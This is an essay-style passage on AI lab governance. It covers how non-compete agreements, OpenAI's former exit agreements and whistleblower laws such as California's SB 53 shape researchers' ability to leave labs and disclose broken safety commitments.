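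Most of the evidence on how non-competes affect mobility comes from outside AI. Michigan banned them for 80 years, until it replaced its competition laws in 1985 and repealed the ban in the process, apparently without legislators noticing. Employers could suddenly enforce non-competes, for reasons unrelated to how many people were changing jobs.

Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming used this accident in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009). They followed inventors through patent records, counting a move when an inventor's later patent belonged to a different company. They compared the change in how often inventors moved in Michigan with the change in other states that didn't enforce non-competes, and allowed for upheavals in the car industry.

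About 8% fewer Michigan inventors changed employers than would otherwise have done so. The drop was larger among inventors whose skills were specific to their company or who worked in narrow technical fields.

An 8% drop is fairly small, but it averages over all inventors, including those who had never signed a non-compete, so the effect on those who had must have been larger. The result for specialists is more relevant to AI labs, because nearly every suitable employer for a researcher who studies the inside of language models may be a competitor. A later study by Marx, Fleming and Jasjit Singh found that Michigan's change also drove inventors to states that still didn't enforce non-competes, which should worry a British government that wants to keep AI researchers.

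The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999) that California's ban on non-competes helped Silicon Valley overtake Route 128, the technology district around Boston. Engineers who changed jobs spread ideas among the valley's companies, and all of them benefited. The companies wouldn't have agreed to this, because each would prefer to stop its own staff from leaving for rivals while hiring everyone else's. California's law took away that choice, whereas Massachusetts enforced non-competes.

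Gilson's explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of two regions that also differed in their industries, universities and investors. The Michigan study supports his claim that non-competes reduce mobility, though not the bigger claim that the ban made Silicon Valley richer.

Faster innovation has mixed effects on safety. The freedom to change employers that Gilson credited with Silicon Valley's success also let Anthropic's founders leave OpenAI and start a competitor within months. Anthropic then produced the industry's first safety framework, but it also became another company racing to develop AI.

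### Would restraints make commitments safer?

A non-compete could help a board facing a threat of mass resignation. In the earlier example of a worker run, the tipping point was 30% once a rival had matched everyone's pay. If a six-month restriction makes leaving worth 25 points less to each researcher, the tipping point rises to 55%, so far more researchers would have to leave to start a run.

The delay would also make a walkout less damaging to the board's mission. If OpenAI's staff had all had to wait six months in 2023, Microsoft would have been paying more than 700 people who could not yet start work, and the board would have had time to rebuild or negotiate.

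But no contract could have made the staff keep working at OpenAI, and they could have demanded that the company waive the restriction. A governing body that wanted to rely on non-competes would need to control the waivers itself. Otherwise, a chief executive could release favoured colleagues and hold everyone else to the contract.

Restrictions would probably do less to slow the spread of methods. In the earlier example, what recruits told rivals cut a lab's longest possible safety pause from six months to four. If garden leave halved the help rivals got from recruits, the lab could pause for 4.8 months. The extra time, a little over three weeks, might be enough to finish an important test. Rivals would still learn from published papers and using the lab's models.

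Restrictions on joining a rival could hold safety researchers back considerably. A one-year restriction would have kept Jan Leike idle from when he left OpenAI until May 2025, months after Anthropic published the research on weapons filters that he contributed to. During that year, OpenAI would have paid one of the field's most experienced people not to work on a problem it had promised to solve.

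A researcher who knows she would have to wait a year before joining a rival is also less likely to resign when her lab breaks a promise. Her managers know this, so they have less reason to act on her complaints. The restriction matters much less to someone who plans to leave AI altogether.

A non-compete would slow the movement of cautious researchers to the most careful lab. But an employee who stays because she can't work elsewhere has little power to resist her employer's decisions. A non-compete mainly strengthens whoever runs the lab, whether that person wants to keep a commitment or drop it. For that reason, California's ban on non-competes is probably better for safety than DeepMind's year-long restrictions, even though it leaves boards more exposed to staff departures.

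### Narrower restraints

A promise by a lab's main investor not to hire the lab's staff would be legally risky in California. Such a promise from Microsoft could have helped OpenAI's board in 2023. But Section 16600 applies even if the person a contract restrains is not a party to it, and a researcher whom Microsoft couldn't hire would have a good argument that the promise restrained her.

In 2010 the US Justice Department sued Apple, Google and four other technology companies over agreements not to approach one another's employees, and four of the companies later paid workers $415 million to settle a related case. A court might be more willing to accept a short agreement that served a genuine investment deal, but a board couldn't count on that in a crisis.

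A lab might do better to restrict the use of its technology rather than where its researchers can work. Its licence to an investor could end if the investor hired more than a tenth of the lab's researchers within a year of a change of chief executive at the lab. Researchers could still join the investor, but they would have no right to use the models they had built at the lab. An investor putting in billions would resist such a term, and a lab short of money might not get it.

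Where non-competes are legal, a lab could exempt people who leave over safety, but it would be hard to prove why someone left. A researcher with a lucrative offer could invent a safety concern to qualify, and one with a real concern might not want to describe it to the managers she was accusing.

A simpler rule would end the non-compete for every researcher when the lab breaks a specified commitment, whatever their reasons for leaving. Suppose Google had agreed in 2014 that DeepMind's non-competes would end if its ethics board went a year without meeting. The board met once, in 2015, so every researcher would have been free to join a rival by the end of 2016. Google could have prevented this by holding a meeting. The agreement wouldn't have guaranteed a useful ethics board, but it would have given Google a reason to keep the board going.

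Google could also let people on garden leave work for governments, universities or nonprofit evaluators. Geoffrey Irving's move from DeepMind to the British government's AI Security Institute shows how useful experience at an AI lab can be to such employers. Google would lose little, because these employers don't compete with it, and they might pay part of the salary.

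## Can a departing researcher reveal that a commitment was broken?

A researcher who can join a rival lab may still not be free to talk about the one she left. Her silence matters because outsiders can read a lab's safety framework but usually can't see whether the lab followed it.

In 2022 Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India, although OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had not yet approved the model. Microsoft denied this until a former OpenAI employee spoke out, according to a 2024 letter to Sam Altman from the Democratic lawmakers Warren and Trahan. The employee was Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit in April 2024. The public therefore learned of the test more than a year later, and only because someone who knew about it had left and was willing to talk.

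Staff were also the source of reports that OpenAI had rushed safety tests of GPT-4 Omni to meet a launch date in May 2024, ten months after it made a safety pledge to the White House. OpenAI said it "didn't cut corners", according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024). A customer couldn't have judged who was right, because a model tested for a week looks much the same as one tested for three months.

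### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement with a lifelong non-disparagement clause, which barred them from criticising the company, even truthfully. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, meaning equity they had already earned.

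The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed these terms in Vox in May 2024. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the departing employees had seven days to decide. OpenAI's documents also allowed it to exclude former employees from tender offers, so someone who kept her shares might still have been unable to sell them.

Kokotajlo had refused to sign. He wrote that the equity he expected to lose was about 85% of his family's net worth, and The New York Times put its value at about $1.7 million. Few people would give up that much for the right to criticise a former employer, especially if they had no specific criticism in mind when they left.

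Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He called the clause that allowed it to do so embarrassing and said he hadn't known about it. Vox then reported that his signature was on 2023 company documents that allowed OpenAI to cancel vested equity, though he may have signed them without reading every clause. The threat of cancellation could have kept former employees quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out, because OpenAI would have had no reason to cancel the equity of people who stayed quiet.

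Within days OpenAI told former employees that they would keep their vested equity. It also released them from the non-disparagement clause, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them. CNBC reported in June that former staff would get the same access to tender offers as current staff. The release made it easier for former employees to oppose the company publicly, and in April 2025 twelve of them, including Kokotajlo, filed a court brief against OpenAI's plan to free its business from the nonprofit's control.

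Even a small drop in each person's chance of revealing a breach can make it much less likely to come out. Suppose five people know about a breach, and each independently has a 10% chance of revealing it after leaving. The chance that at least one of them does is 41%. If fear of losing equity cuts each person's chance to 2%, the chance that the breach comes out falls to about 10%.

Whistleblowers also complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to give up their right to whistleblower rewards and to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. The commission's rules forbid companies, including private ones, from obstructing people who want to report possible securities violations.

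Senator Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman that the agreements might be "stifling your employees". According to Whistleblower Network News' *Following whistleblower disclosure, senators demand answers from OpenAI*, a group of senators also asked about the agreements. In their letter, which Senator Schatz's office published, they noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to have strict policies against retaliation and asked whether the company followed such policies itself.

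OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to disclose information to the authorities, and it published a policy on raising concerns that October. The commission is not known to have publicly penalized OpenAI. It often investigates in private, so the lack of a known penalty doesn't show whether it found the complaint justified.

### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former AI lab employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking labs to accept four principles. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and six withheld their names. The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024) reported that the signatories wanted researchers to be able to raise concerns inside their companies and in public without fear of retaliation.

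| Principle | What labs have done |
|---|---|
| Don't forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away vested pay | OpenAI dropped its threat to vested equity. Anthropic promised in its October 2024 framework not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop people raising safety concerns |
| Give current and former staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation | OpenAI and Anthropic have anonymous internal channels, but these don't automatically pass reports to an independent organisation |
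| Let staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, provided they protect trade secrets | OpenAI's policy recognises a right to report to regulators, which the law largely required anyway |
| Don't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed | No leading lab is known to have accepted this |

Anthropic made its promise after a similar, smaller embarrassment. In July 2024, its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses. He said anyone who had signed one was free to disclose that and to raise safety concerns.

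The labs' reluctance to accept the last principle is understandable, because it would let an employee decide that the internal process had failed and then publish a company secret. The signers did agree that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous process if the lab had one. But a lab and a worried employee could easily disagree about whether the process was adequate.

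The letter gave few details about what the signers had seen. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* was sympathetic to people who give early warnings, but observed that the harms from language models had so far been "funnier than they have been terrifying". This was a fair challenge, but it is hard to answer without giving specifics, which confidentiality agreements often forbid.

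### Whom the law protects

A law can protect a whistleblower by making a contract that silences her unenforceable, by forbidding her employer from punishing her, or by doing both. This table covers the laws most relevant to AI labs, including a federal bill that Congress has not passed.

| Law | Whom it protects | Whom they may tell | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Managers, colleagues in such roles who can investigate, the Attorney General and federal authorities | A lawsuit, a court order and legal fees |
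| California Labor Code section 1102.5 | All employees | Managers, colleagues who can investigate, and government agencies | Lost pay, damages and a penalty of up to $10,000 |
| New York Labor Law section 740 | Current and former employees, and some individual contractors | Supervisors and public bodies | Reinstatement, lost pay and sometimes punitive damages |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, former staff and job applicants | The employer, the authorities and, under certain conditions, the public | Compensation and temporary court orders, under national law |
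| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Current and former employees, and contractors | Supervisors, federal regulators and Congress | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

SB 53 applies to reports that a lab has broken the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe what she reports, but she doesn't have to be right. If she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

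Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, update them monthly on the status of their reports, and brief directors at least quarterly. The briefings could help part-time directors like those OpenAI had in 2023, because the information would reach them even if the chief executive preferred not to pass it on.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks but has no whistleblower section. Staff in New York must rely on the state's general labour law, which protects former employees. Before going to a public body, they usually have to make a good-faith effort to tell their employer, with exceptions for imminent danger and cases where the employer might destroy evidence.

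Since August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models, opened a secure channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. A person who reports to the authorities can go public if the authorities take no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. She can go public at once if she reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger or that the authorities are unlikely to deal with the problem.

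Senator Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with support from both parties. It would protect people who report that a lab failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to the public, even if the lab broke no existing law. It would also stop labs from making employees waive these rights in a contract. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

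### If a required test was skipped

Suppose a researcher at a large lab in San Francisco tests whether AI models can help people make biological weapons. A week before her last day, she learns that managers released a model without running a test that the lab's published framework requires.

In theory, a departing researcher can safely tell her manager about a broken commitment, or she can use an anonymous reporting channel. Anonymity won't protect her much if, for example, only three people knew about a missing test.

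SB 53 also lets her tell the Attorney General. The law requires a large developer to follow its published framework, so she has reasonable cause to think the lab has broken the law. If the lab announced that the test had taken place, it may have broken the law again by making a misleading statement. But if the test appears only in a voluntary policy outside the lab's SB 53 framework, she would have to show that skipping it created a catastrophic danger, which is much harder. At Anthropic, whose Responsible Scaling Policy is separate from its SB 53 documents, whether the law protects an employee could depend on which document contains the commitment.

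A colleague who builds the lab's chatbot and only overheard that the test hadn't happened probably falls outside SB 53's narrow definition of who is protected. But California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of a statute, including SB 53. A freelance tester has a weaker position, because neither law mentions contractors.

In New York, the researcher would normally have to raise the matter with her employer before going to the state. Until the RAISE Act takes effect, she might have to argue that the missing test endangered public health or safety, because breaking a framework doesn't yet violate New York law.

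A researcher could report from anywhere to the EU's AI Office that her lab had not run a safety test, because labs that offer their most capable models in Europe have a legal duty to evaluate them. French law would protect her from dismissal for reporting it if she worked in the lab's Paris office, but if she worked in San Francisco and was fired, a European court could probably do little to get her job back.

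If the lab is publicly listed, as Anthropic now is, she may have another route. Federal law protects employees of listed companies who tell a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress about what they reasonably believe is fraud against shareholders. A lab's false statement to investors that it had completed a test might qualify, if the test mattered enough to influence a reasonable investor.

None of the American laws in the table would clearly protect a departing researcher who told a journalist or an outside safety group. Only the European rules would, usually after the authorities have had a chance to act. She can tell a lawyer. The Defend Trade Secrets Act also gives her immunity if she discloses a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or a government official solely to report a suspected violation of law.

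A departing researcher would be wise to report a broken commitment before she leaves. SB 53 protects a "covered employee" and doesn't mention former ones, so it isn't clear whether it protects her if the lab retaliates after her last day, for example by suing her or making it harder for her to sell her shares. But many people don't feel able to speak until they have left.

### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

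In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company told CBS News that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in that July. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

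Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on 8 October in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the company's safety bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee. They wrote that they had followed the company's norms at the time, and denied leaking information to the press about a new kind of model that would be harder to monitor. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable by people. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details before sharing material.

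The researchers said OpenAI gave them different reasons. Korbak said the company told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said she had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and had told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive message by accident.

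OpenAI disputed their account, saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and followed an investigation that found violations of clear policies, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but didn't say what any of the three had disclosed.

Later reports named another outside contact, Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at the safety group Redwood Research. OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found Signal chats with him in which messages were set to delete automatically. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that the company suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to him. The researchers said they had never shared confidential information with anyone outside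 the company.

Many people set messages to delete for ordinary privacy, so the deletions don't prove that the researchers did anything wrong. But neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use those chats to prove what was or wasn't said. OpenAI may also have evidence it can't publish without exposing the same secrets or intruding on employees' privacy. It could still have described the type of information involved, and until it does, its staff can't tell what conduct it was punishing.

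The three wrote that OpenAI was developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation "in real time". A researcher might therefore reasonably think he was doing his job while a security team reasonably thought he had broken a rule. This is a strong reason for OpenAI to say clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups, as the letter requests.

OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks (The Decoder, *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*). Aschenbrenner said the official reason was mainly a document he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier. He also said the company told him that it dismissed him instead of just warning him because of a memo he had written about its security. Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI #8* that, if true, this looked like retaliation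 against a whistleblower. OpenAI later said that Aschenbrenner's security concerns had not led to his departure.

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats responded to the new case by asking Altman to promise not to dismiss employees for sharing safety information, and to say what the three had disclosed and to whom (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

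SB 53 might help the researchers if they could show that OpenAI really dismissed them for raising dangers with their managers. It would help much less if OpenAI dismissed them for talking to Greenblatt, because the law's list of recipients doesn't include outside researchers. It is less clear whether the law would cover talking to METR, since OpenAI had brought it in to investigate. None of the three has publicly accused OpenAI of breaking a specific safety commitment, though they feared it might use their dismissal to limit METR's access. In September, OpenAI had promised outside evaluators access like an employee's, but that access is of little use if employees are afraid to talk to them.

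### What should stay secret?

Labs have good reasons to guard some information, because foreign governments would like to steal their models and a detailed account of a lab's security weaknesses could help them. Free Press Journal noted that the October dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met. A company in that situation will worry about private chats with outsiders.

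A leaked model design may also leave the public worse off by helping a less careful competitor catch up, even if the person who shared it only meant to warn people. Korbak and colleagues similarly complained that the press leak they denied had undermined their efforts to get companies to agree to limits on models that people can't monitor.

Labs also need staff to disagree frankly. An engineer may hesitate to write "I think this model is dangerous" if the sentence could appear in a newspaper without the ten replies that changed her mind. But staff who see a colleague dismissed after talking to an auditor may also stop writing down their doubts, for fear of punishment.

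The case for disclosure is strongest when a lab has already had a chance to tell the truth and hasn't. The House Democrats wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. Constantin reported that OpenAI left those warnings out of its August reply to an earlier letter from Congress. Lawmakers had asked the company directly, but they learned about the warnings from the press.

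Revealing that a lab broke a safety commitment rarely requires revealing how its models work, so it conflicts less with protecting technical secrets than it may seem to. For example, "The lab released this model on 3 May without the biological test its framework requires" contains no technical secret. "The safety team received 4% of the promised computing power" doesn't either, because a rival would learn nothing useful from the percentage unless it also knew the total.

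A lab could therefore keep strict confidentiality terms for model weights, designs, training methods and unfixed security flaws, while listing facts that current and former staff may always disclose. The list could include whether a required test took place, whether a promised safeguard was in use, who approved an exception, and how much of a resource pledge the lab had delivered. The list should also include the terms of the exit agreement.

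Technical evidence could go to a smaller group, such as the Attorney General, a government testing institute or an evaluator the lab has already approved. They could check whether the lab had really skipped a test or had replaced it with a better one. If they did nothing within 90 days, the employee could publish the fact that the lab had broken its commitment, but not the evidence. She could publish sooner if people were in immediate danger, unless publishing would increase the danger.

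The lab would have to give up its power to punish these disclosures by cancelling vested equity or blocking share sales. It could still sue someone who published its code. Some employees would misread a test record or exaggerate a minor breach, and the lab would then have to correct them in public, which would be annoying and occasionally expensive. But the lab would have the records to do so, while an outsider checking whether it kept its commitment may have no evidence except the employee's account.
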